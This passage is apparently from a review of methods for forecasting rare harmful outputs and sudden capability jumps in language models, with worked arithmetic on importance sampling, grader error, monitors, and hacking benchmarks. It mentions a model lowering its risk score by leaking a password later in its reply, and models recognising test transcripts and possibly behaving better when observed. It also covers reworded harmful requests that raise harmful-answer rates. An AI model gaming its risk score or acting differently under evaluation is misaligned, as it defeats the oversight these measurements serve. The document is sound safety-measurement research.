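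Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the model itself so that its tail follows the line. On the toxic prompts, training that changed the model as little as possible cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. However, a model trained to lower its risk score may learn to do so without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply. They checked for this in the password experiment by sampling longer replies and found no leaks after training.

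### Measuring a probability too small to count

Step two of the method requires an elicitation probability for every test query, and estimating these probabilities by sampling takes a lot of compute. If a query produces harm once in 1,000 tries on average, 100 samples will contain no harmful output about 90% of the time. One remedy is to pool information across queries. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) fit a beta-binomial distribution, which treats the queries' probabilities as draws from a shared beta distribution. They report that, when data are limited, this predicts the effect of many repeated attempts more accurately than standard methods.

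Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a harmful answer separately for each query in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They first show how misleading a single answer can be, by giving five models 313 undisguised harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The ranking of models also changed with the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 samples per request.

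To avoid sampling 10,000 answers, they use importance sampling. They alter the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from this altered version, and correct for the difference. If x₁ to xₖ are the k sampled answers, the estimate is

(1/k) × the sum of h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

The value of h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model gives the answer xᵢ, and q(xᵢ) is the probability that the altered model gives it. An answer that the altered model gives 2,000 times as often as the original has a weight of 1/2,000.

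Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered model does so 20% of the time. A developer who samples 500 answers from the original has a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones. In 500 answers from the altered model, about 100 would be harmful, with an average weight of 0.0005. The estimate is then 100 × 0.0005/500, or one in 10,000, which matches the original model's rate.

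The estimate is unreliable if a few answers have very large weights, so the altered model has to stay close to the original while giving many more harmful answers. Angell and colleagues tried different degrees of alteration on a tenth of the requests and picked the one that should give the steadiest estimates. Their estimates from 1,000 samples per request mostly agreed with plain counts from 10,000. Overall, their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting. The counts are a rough standard, since ten harmful answers in 10,000 are compatible with any true rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

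They then used these estimates to forecast the risk from new queries. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

For example, if 1% of test queries exceed 10%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new queries will. Angell and colleagues checked this on 7,725 reworded requests, using 30% of them to forecast the other 70%, and found good agreement. This test was much easier than the one Jones and colleagues used, because the new set was little more than twice the size of the test set. The random split also probably put different wordings of the same request on both sides. When no test query exceeds τ, the formula gives a risk of zero, so it can't replace the extrapolated line.

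Angell and colleagues point out that the two methods complement each other. Importance sampling can supply elicitation probabilities for harmful answers in any wording, and the line can extend them to more queries. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) draws the same distinction between estimating the probability of one rare event precisely and forecasting how risk grows with scale. Angell and colleagues' method needs access to the model's internal weights, which outside testers usually lack for commercial models. They tested it only on single questions to fairly small models that do not reason before answering.

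### Grades and votes on single exchanges

A monitor that watches conversations as they happen must warn of a harmful reply before it reaches the user. To train one, people or another model grade past replies, and the monitor learns to predict each grade from the conversation up to that point. Angell and colleagues used a judge that gives grades of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and they counted 0.75 or more as harmful. A monitor could learn from the grades themselves or only from whether they reached 0.75.

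When several people rate each exchange, a majority label can hide large differences. Suppose ten people rate every exchange, and each rater has a 20% chance of calling the reply harmful in type A conversations and a 5% chance in type B. Six or more raters will object to about one exchange in 157 of type A and practically none of type B. A classifier trained only on majority labels needs hundreds of exchanges to detect the difference. Individual votes reveal it much sooner, since ten exchanges of each type produce about 20 objections for A and 5 for B.

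Training on votes requires little change to a classifier. If s is the share of raters who object and q is the monitor's forecast, the training error for that exchange is

−s ln q − (1 − s) ln(1 − q),

which is the usual binary cross-entropy with s in place of the 0 or 1. The forecast is then the chance that a randomly chosen rater would object, which differs from the chance that a majority would. If each of ten raters independently has a 40% chance of objecting, at least six of them will do so only 17% of the time.

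In *Ex Machina* (2017), Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon trained classifiers to detect personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, each labelled by about ten people. Training on the share of votes gave a better classifier than training on the majority verdict. Their models were simple, based on short runs of letters or words, and classified comments that had already been written. The result supports thresholding a regression, but a monitor for conversations with a language model must predict a reply that does not exist yet, which is harder.

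As with wave heights, exchanges with the same expected grade can carry different risks. An exchange certain to get 0.5 has the same expected grade as one equally likely to get 0 or 1, but only the second can reach 0.75. The monitor should therefore predict the probability of each grade and add the probabilities of 0.75 and 1.

The grades add little information if almost all exchanges get 0 or 1, or if the middle grades have different causes from the high ones. For example, a reply may get 0.5 because the model was willing to help but knew too little, and such replies provide little evidence about when a better-informed model would refuse.

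A developer could also train a monitor to predict elicitation probabilities. If the developer samples only one reply to a query with a 1% chance of producing harm, the query is labeled 0 99 times out of 100 and looks the same as a harmless one. Importance sampling would give the monitor a training target near 1%. Angell and colleagues did not train a monitor this way.

### Spikes from week to week

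Rates of harm also change while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of the typical kind of misbehaviour varied more over the weeks of one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Changes that OpenAI made to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues did not try to forecast it, and the other studies in this section use data without dates, so no study here compares a forecast of next week's rate with a classifier trained on past spikes.

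A short record would be a serious problem for the classifier. The conversations in the OpenAI study came from August 2025 to March 2026, about 30 weeks. If spikes happen in 3% of weeks, only about one of those weeks would contain a spike. A classifier can't learn from a single example, while a model of the weekly rate could use all 30 values. Combining the 20 kinds of misbehaviour would give 600 weekly values, but many would rise or fall together whenever the model or its instructions changed.

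Some spikes would be sampling noise. Suppose the true rate of harmful replies is constant at 20 per 100,000, the developer grades 100,000 replies a week, and a spike is a week with more than 30 harmful replies. Chance alone will then produce a spike about once in 74 weeks, and nothing known the week before could predict it. With a million graded replies a week and a limit of 300, this would almost never happen. A forecaster who models the counts can allow for this noise, but a yes/no label is the same whether the true rate rose or the count passed the limit by chance.

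Real spikes in harmful outputs may well have their own causes, such as a new release, a change of instructions or a trick that spreads among users. The developer knows its own release dates and can use them as a predictor, but it has no advance notice of when a trick will spread.

Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among recent queries. It could rise before any harmful output appears, and extrapolating the trend would give an estimate of how much longer the model could run at low risk. This applies the indirect route over time, with near-misses as the warning. They propose it as an extension and did not test it.

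### When the grader is wrong

All of these methods need a grader to decide which outputs are harmful, and when harm is rare, the grader's mistakes can outnumber the harmful outputs. Suppose 100 outputs in a million are harmful, a rate of 0.01%. A grader that catches 90 of them but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones will flag about 1,090 outputs, about 1,000 of them wrongly. The apparent rate of harm is then about 11 times the true rate. If the true rate doubles, the number of flags rises by only 8%, to about 1,180, so the increase would be easy to overlook.

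In principle, the developer can correct for this. If h is the grader's hit rate and f its false-alarm rate, the true rate is

(flag rate − f) / (h − f).

With h = 90% and f = 0.1%, this gives 0.01%, the correct harm rate. But if the developer believes that f is 0.08%, the estimate is 0.032%, more than three times the correct rate. If the developer believes f is 0.12%, the estimate is negative. To measure f with a standard error of 0.001 percentage points, a tenth of the harm rate, the developer would need about ten million outputs known to be harmless.

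People who check only the flagged outputs would read 1,090 outputs instead of a million, and could throw out most of the 1,000 false alarms. They would still not see the 10 harmful outputs that the grader missed. A second automatic grader might make the same mistakes as the first.

Good graders can have false-alarm rates much lower than 0.1%. In the OpenAI study, the grader for self-harm content flagged 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. Even if all those flags were wrong, its false-alarm rate on that traffic would be below 0.004%. The accuracy of the forecasts doesn't show how many of the flags were right, because Williams and colleagues used the same grader for the forecasts and the outcomes, so both could contain the same errors and still agree.

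Methods that extrapolate from the riskiest queries are especially sensitive to grading errors. If a grader consistently mislabels the answers to one harmless chemistry question as harmful, that question gets an elicitation probability near 100% and ranks at the top. The fit uses only ten points, so one such query can change the forecast substantially. People should read a sample of answers to each of the top ten queries before fitting the line.

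Importance sampling does not remove the problem either. In the example with 500 answers from the altered model, harmful answers have an average weight of 0.0005 and harmless ones have an average weight of 1.25, so one harmless answer flagged by mistake counts as much as 2,500 harmful ones. Importance sampling reduces the error from sampling too few answers, but on average the grader's false alarms inflate the estimate as much as they inflate a plain count.

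### Queries and harms that the test lacks

After release, people may send queries that differ from those in the test. This seems to be a moderate problem for estimating average rates of harm. When Williams and colleagues replaced recent ChatGPT conversations with WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. They estimate that if the simulated environment had been perfect, changes in what people asked would have caused an error of at most about 2.5-fold for GPT-5.4. They warn that this may not hold if a model's new abilities change how people use it.

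Results for the riskiest queries are much more sensitive to which queries are tested. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each harmful request in 25 ways, without trying to make it more effective. For one request, Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst of the 25 wordings. A test set with only the original wording would make that request look safe. In the password experiment, when Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest kind, the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also proved that two sets of queries can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ enormously in their worst cases.

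Models may also behave differently in tests than in real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to distinguish transcripts of tests from those of real conversations. It identified at least 98.9% of the tests in every group and mistook only 5.4% of the real conversations for tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its measured elicitation probabilities will be too low, and fitting the tail more carefully won't correct them. Replayed conversations reduce this risk, because GPT-5.2 mistook them for tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

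A new kind of harm is harder to prepare for because someone has to identify the behaviour before anyone can grade it or measure its elicitation probability. Calculator hacking, for example, first appeared with GPT-5.1. Forecasts of sexual or violent content would not have revealed it, whether they predicted a rate or a yes/no label. Williams and colleagues later found that an automated search through simulated GPT-5.1 conversations would have revealed it before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one behaviour, and a fairly common one. Once someone has identified a new harm, a grader can measure how often it occurred in earlier weeks if the developer has kept the conversations.

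## Early warning of capability jumps

A new AI model can sometimes do things that its predecessors couldn't, such as break into a well-defended computer network. Developers and governments want advance warning because safeguards take time to prepare. They usually track a benchmark score, which is the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model completes. A capability jump is a gain in measured performance much larger than expected from the earlier trend. As with waves, a forecaster can predict the score and then apply a threshold to the prediction, or train a classifier on which past models showed a jump.

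### How steady progress can look sudden

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. If the model has the same probability of getting each step right, independently of the others, its chance of completing the task is that probability raised to the power of 20.

| Per-step accuracy | Average number of correct steps | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
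| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 98% | 19.6 | 67% |

In a 20-step task where every step must be correct and errors are independent, raising per-step accuracy from 80% to 90% adds two correct steps on average but only 11 percentage points to the completion rate. Raising it from 90% to 98% adds just 1.6 correct steps but 55 points. Counting only completed tasks is a form of binarization, since a run with 19 correct steps scores 0, the same as one that fails immediately. Someone who tracked per-step accuracy could anticipate the jump in completion rate.

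Small new skills can also have large effects. If a model that gets 90% of steps right learns to correct half of its mistakes, it will get 95% right, which about triples its completion rate on a task with 20 steps that must all be right.

This arithmetic explains much of a dispute over "emergent abilities", which Wei and colleagues described in 2022 as abilities that small language models lacked and larger ones had. Scores on some tasks stayed near chance as models grew, then rose sharply, so extrapolating from the small models gave no warning. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the scoring method could produce such jumps. For example, when models add two long numbers, exact-match scoring gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit, so scores can jump even if the share of correct digits rises steadily as models grow.

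The reply shows that some jumps are predictable with a better measure, but they can still do harm. A 20-step attack on a computer network does no damage if it fails at step 19, but may do a lot if it completes every step.

Later researchers found that the choice of score doesn't explain every jump. A 2024 study by Du and colleagues, mentioned in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), links some jumps to thresholds in the model's loss, which is its logarithmic score for predicting the next piece of a text (lower is better). Other studies suggest that luck in training also contributes.

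### When training runs split into success and failure

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes an experiment with many models that differed only in size and random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the training data. The models had to add longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes, the scores fell into a high cluster and a low one. As a result, scores rose smoothly with model size for some seeds but jumped for others, because the run at one size landed in the low cluster and the run at the next size landed in the high one.

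An average is misleading when runs split between high and low scores. Suppose three runs out of ten score 95% and the other seven score 5%. The average is 32%, although no run scores close to that. If the event threshold is 50%, a forecast of the average gives no warning, even though the chance of a jump is 30%. If six in ten runs succeed at the next size, the average rises to 59%, which looks like gradual progress. A two-part model, which forecasts the chance of success separately from the score, would describe these runs better.

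*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found similar randomness within training runs. It examined ten runs of Pythia, a family of public language models, at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Abilities appeared abruptly and at random times, when a model learned which earlier words to attend to for the task.

These models are tiny by current standards. A developer usually trains its largest model only once, and nobody is likely to train ten copies to check whether they behave the same way. Averaging over many abilities may partly reduce the random variation between training runs, so a broad benchmark could be easier to forecast than a single dangerous skill.

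### From compute to a benchmark score

Before a training run begins, developers know roughly how much compute (the number of arithmetic operations) it will use. They can train a series of smaller models and extrapolate from those.

The two-step method first forecasts the loss from compute, then the score from the loss. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the usual formula for the second step:

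score ≈ a × σ(b(L − l₀)) + c,

where L is the loss, σ is the S-shaped logistic function, and a, b, c and l₀ are constants fitted to the smaller models. The one-step method fits the score to compute without using the loss. Krajewski and colleagues propose

−ln Q = A / C^α,

where Q is the score, C is compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, where guessing earns some marks, they first rescale the score so that guessing gets 0.

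The 20-step task suggests why such a formula might work. If q is the per-step accuracy, then −ln Q = 20 × (−ln q). If −ln q falls as a power of compute, −ln Q falls with the same power, and only A is 20 times larger. With α = 0.3, every tenfold increase in compute halves −ln Q. If a model completes 1.2% of tasks, models with 10, 100 and 1,000 times the compute would complete 11%, 33% and 57%. This is only an illustration, because Krajewski and colleagues don't claim to know why their formula fits.

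Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the curves to smaller runs and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The one-step formula was off by 2.0% of the score on average, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-step method. They attribute the gap to first-step errors that carry over into the second step. But on average the two-step curves also fitted the smaller runs less well, so some of the gap may come from the shape of the curves. In a separate set of results covering all twelve benchmarks, the one-step error averaged 4.7%, ranging from under 1% on a set of science questions to 13% on a coding test.

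Krajewski and colleagues compare a one-step method, which they call "direct", with a two-step method. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) calls the one-step approach "end-to-end". Both methods predict a number without using yes/no labels, so both are indirect in the credit-scoring sense. The comparison therefore doesn't test whether a classifier would do better.

This approach also gives little indication of when an ability will first appear. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than five percentage points above guessing, because those scores were too noisy, and found that forecasts became reliable only above some amount of compute that varied by task. Their formula can predict how fast an ability will grow once it is visible, but it cannot be fitted to a task that every model so far has failed. They mention a longer extrapolation by OpenAI, which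 forecast GPT-4's average log pass rate on coding problems from models with as little as a thousandth of the compute, though performance on individual problems did not always improve with scale.

Several groups have tried to improve how loss is used in forecasts instead of abandoning it. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that a single average loss hides useful information. It trains a neural network on the losses for individual pieces of text and on the accuracy so far, and reports predictions 44% better than those of logistic curves over 66 tasks. *Item Response Scaling Laws* points out that the logistic fit is sensitive to its starting values, and uses a statistical method from exam analysis to avoid fitting in two steps.

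*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) looks for measures that follow accuracy more closely than loss does, and uses them to forecast about 18 times further ahead in compute. It cites Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), who argue that accuracy is hard to predict from loss because accuracy on a multiple-choice question depends on which option the model ranks first. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 40% is scored as correct if the most likely wrong answer has 30%, but not if it has 45%. The loss on the right answer is the same in both cases. Forecasting accuracy through an intermediate measure may therefore be less of a problem than choosing which measure to use.

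### Looking for an ability before it shows

Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of a task, can reveal an ability earlier. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that it makes an ability appear in less capable models. They fine-tuned small models on varying amounts of data and fitted a curve to predict when larger models would show the ability. In some cases, they correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have it. They used the fitted curve to answer a yes-or-no question, so this is again the indirect route. Large models had already shown the ability on all four benchmarks they chose, so the method has yet to be shown to work on a benchmark where nobody knows the answer.

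The other approach is to sample many attempts and measure very low success rates. At a per-step accuracy of 60%, a model completes the 20-step task about once in 27,000 tries, and at 70% about once in 1,250. A test with 100 attempts will probably show no successes for either model. With 100,000 attempts, the first would succeed about 4 times and the second about 80, so the forecaster would see the success rate rising rapidly before an ordinary test recorded any successes. Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities for harmful outputs similarly.

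Krajewski and colleagues extended their formula to repeated attempts at coding problems, where a model gets credit if any of k tries succeeds. They fitted it to smaller models with up to 32 tries each and predicted the held-out results with an average error of 7.9%. Coding suits this approach because a program can check the answers and each attempt takes little compute. The approach is much harder to apply to tasks that take a model hours.

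### Scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, after showing that people could solve every game. Scores rose quickly within six months.

| Month | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

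Between March and July, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%. A straight line through the March result and GPT-5.5's would have put September's score below 1%. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a newsletter article written before Opus 5 came out, Alberto extended the newer, steeper line and expected models to saturate the benchmark by the end of the year. His forecast was still undecided in September on the standard test set-up. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a score of 99.9% on a set-up that preserves the model's reasoning between requests, and on that measure his forecast came true almost four months early.

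The scoring formula makes progress look more sudden. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for a level is the square of the ratio of the number of actions a person needs to the number the model needs. A model that needs five times as many actions as a person scores 4%, one that needs twice as many scores 25%, and one that needs a quarter more scores 64%. The number of actions is therefore a better quantity to extrapolate than the score. Efficiency can't account for the whole rise, though, because Opus 5 also solved five games that no model had solved before.

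Test settings affected scores about as much as a new model did. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% when it kept its earlier reasoning and summarized old context. The model's official score was 7.8%. That is a nearly fivefold difference, but OpenAI claims only a threefold gain in its own post, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), so the two scores may not be fully comparable. Either way, a trend in official scores could not have predicted a gain that came from changing two settings on an existing model.

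Targeted training may also have contributed to the jump. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games became public, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that the model improved much less on Witness, a private benchmark of similar games. This doesn't prove that Anthropic trained for the benchmark, but if the company did, its staff knew about a cause of the jump that outsiders couldn't see in earlier scores.

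### The British trend in hacking ability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures hacking ability by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% success rate on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. A time horizon is easier to extrapolate than a percentage score because it isn't capped at 100%.

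In November 2025, AISI estimated that this time horizon was doubling every eight months, which is 2.8-fold growth per year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth per year, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

AISI had tested how much its February estimate depended on any one model. Leaving out a single model gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This narrow range measures only how consistent past models are with one another, and the next models can still depart from all of them. AISI says that its curve is not a prediction, so the miss is more a failure of trend extrapolation than of AISI.

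Mythos Preview beat the trend, but the results don't establish by how much. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and the model completed all six on every attempt. The yes/no label is therefore more reliable than a numerical estimate of the jump. A regression can still use the result by treating it as a value known only to lie above some limit.

Token budgets affect these measurements too. A separate study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when it could use ten million tokens (pieces of text) instead of two million. At Lyptus's rate, that equals about ten months of progress. A forecaster therefore has to predict how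 many tokens users will allow for each task as well as how good the next model will be.

The largest surprise came in December 2026, when AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had spent five months building. Unlike earlier networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak route for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on other hacking tests in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

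| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy (AISI) | 0% | 100% of completed runs |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |

The two models differ less on Irregular's tests than on Zero Energy, perhaps because each of Irregular's scores averages several challenges, while Zero Energy is a single task that a run either completes or fails. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 76%. If GPT-5.6 Sol had 12 attempts, failing them all is compatible with a rate as high as 22%. On a 20-step task, raising the per-step accuracy from 93% to 98.6% would increase the success rate by about that much. The true difference may well be larger, but a move from no successes to no failures doesn't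 prove that the underlying skill jumped as much.

Repeated sampling could in principle have shown whether GPT-5.6 Sol was getting close, but 10,000 attempts would cost about $1.7 million at $168 each, the cost of a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Counting completed steps is cheaper, and AISI does this for The Last Ones, an easier network whose attack has 32 known steps. Zero Energy has no planted route, so it is less clear what would count as halfway.

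### Why past jumps make poor training data

A direct classifier would need many past releases, each labeled by whether a jump followed. Suppose a forecaster collects results for 20 leading models on 50 benchmarks, and one release in ten brings a jump. That gives 1,000 results but perhaps only two releases with jumps, which is too few for any classifier to learn much from. Using more benchmarks would add few independent events, because a better model tends to improve on many benchmarks at once.

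The labels also depend on the trend the forecaster assumes. Suppose a model is released six months after its predecessor, with a time horizon 2.5 times as long. AISI's November estimate of an eight-month doubling time implies growth by a factor of 1.7 over that period, and its February estimate of 4.7 months implies a factor of 2.4. If a jump means beating the trend by at least 40%, this release is a jump only under the November estimate.

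Benchmarks don't last long enough to build up a record of large gains. ARC-AGI-3 scores went from below 1% to 62.7% in about six months, which leaves room for few more large gains. A forecaster who moves to a harder benchmark has to start again with scores near zero.

Small models could supply more labels. A laboratory can train hundreds of them with different random seeds and record which ones learn to add long numbers. A classifier might then find signs early in training that a model will succeed. It is unknown whether those signs would carry over to much larger models and to skills such as hacking.

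### Yes/no forecasts from experts

Experts may help where a classifier can't, because people can forecast an event that has never happened. They may have information that a trend in past scores doesn't contain, for example that a company is training on a particular kind of task, that a new version will use more compute per attempt, or that engineers have fixed a common cause of failure.

The 2026 record of such forecasts is not encouraging. AISI had predicted that no model released that year would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told *The Guardian*, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

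One failed prediction is weak evidence about the forecasters, especially without a probability. If they had put the chance of success at 10%, the result would be a moderate surprise that good forecasters should get one time in ten. If they had put it at 0.1%, it would be a serious error. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian news article, reports that AISI raised its forecasts throughout 2026 and progress still exceeded them. This is more worrying, because repeated errors in the same direction suggest a bias. However, the errors may share one cause, a general acceleration, and so be fewer separate mistakes than they seem.

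According to Help Net Security, a misconfigured router also made the test easier than AISI had intended, because it let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. There were no human defenders, and one standard Windows protection was off. AISI nevertheless regards the results as a minimum, since more computing time or human guidance could improve them. An expert who is asked whether a model will "solve Zero Energy" has to forecast the test's flaws as well as the model's ability.

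It would be better to ask experts for probabilities at several levels, such as the chance that a model will complete 10, 20 or all 32 steps of The Last Ones by a given date. Their answers form a rough distribution, so even partial progress gives some evidence about whether they are too cautious. Experts could also estimate what trends don't show, such as the chance that a company will train specifically for a skill, and a regression could estimate the size of the resulting gain.

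### Alert thresholds with a safety margin

Since any forecast may come too late, a developer can set an alert threshold below the level of ability it considers dangerous and start preparing safeguards when a model reaches that threshold. The alert threshold is a value of the measured ability, in hours or per cent, whereas an alarm cut-off is a probability.

The gap between the alert threshold and the dangerous level should cover the growth that can happen before safeguards are ready. Suppose a time horizon of eight hours is dangerous, the developer tests every three months, and safeguards take another three months to build. A model could fall just short of the alert threshold at one test and not trigger the alert until the next, so the gap has to cover six months of growth.

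| Assumed progress | Growth in six months | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 8 months | 1.7-fold | 4.8 hours |
| Doubling every 4.7 months | 2.4-fold | 3.3 hours |
| Doubling every 4.7 months, plus a threefold jump | 7.3-fold | 1.1 hours |

A developer that used AISI's November estimate would have set its alert threshold too high, judging by the February estimate. Lowering the threshold to allow for a threefold jump protects against a surprise, but if progress stays on trend, the alert comes about 13 months before the danger instead of six. The right margin depends on how the harm from a late alert compares with the delay and expense of a needless one.

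Setting an alert threshold below the danger level may give no earlier warning on a pass/fail test. On Zero Energy, success rose from 0% of completed runs with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6 Astra would have crossed a 10% alert threshold and a 50% danger level at the same time. An easier test, The Last Ones, would have given more warning, because Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it in April 2026, about five months before GPT-6 Astra came out.

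Developers can also build in a margin by acting on a small probability that a model is already dangerous. OpenAI has a "Critical" level for hacking ability. In August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra would reach this level, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. OpenAI later concluded that Astra had reached the level. Waiting for proof would have left less time for safeguards.

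OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky. Astra still failed to refuse 8.5% of the test requests, so even a timely alert may not leave a developer fully prepared.
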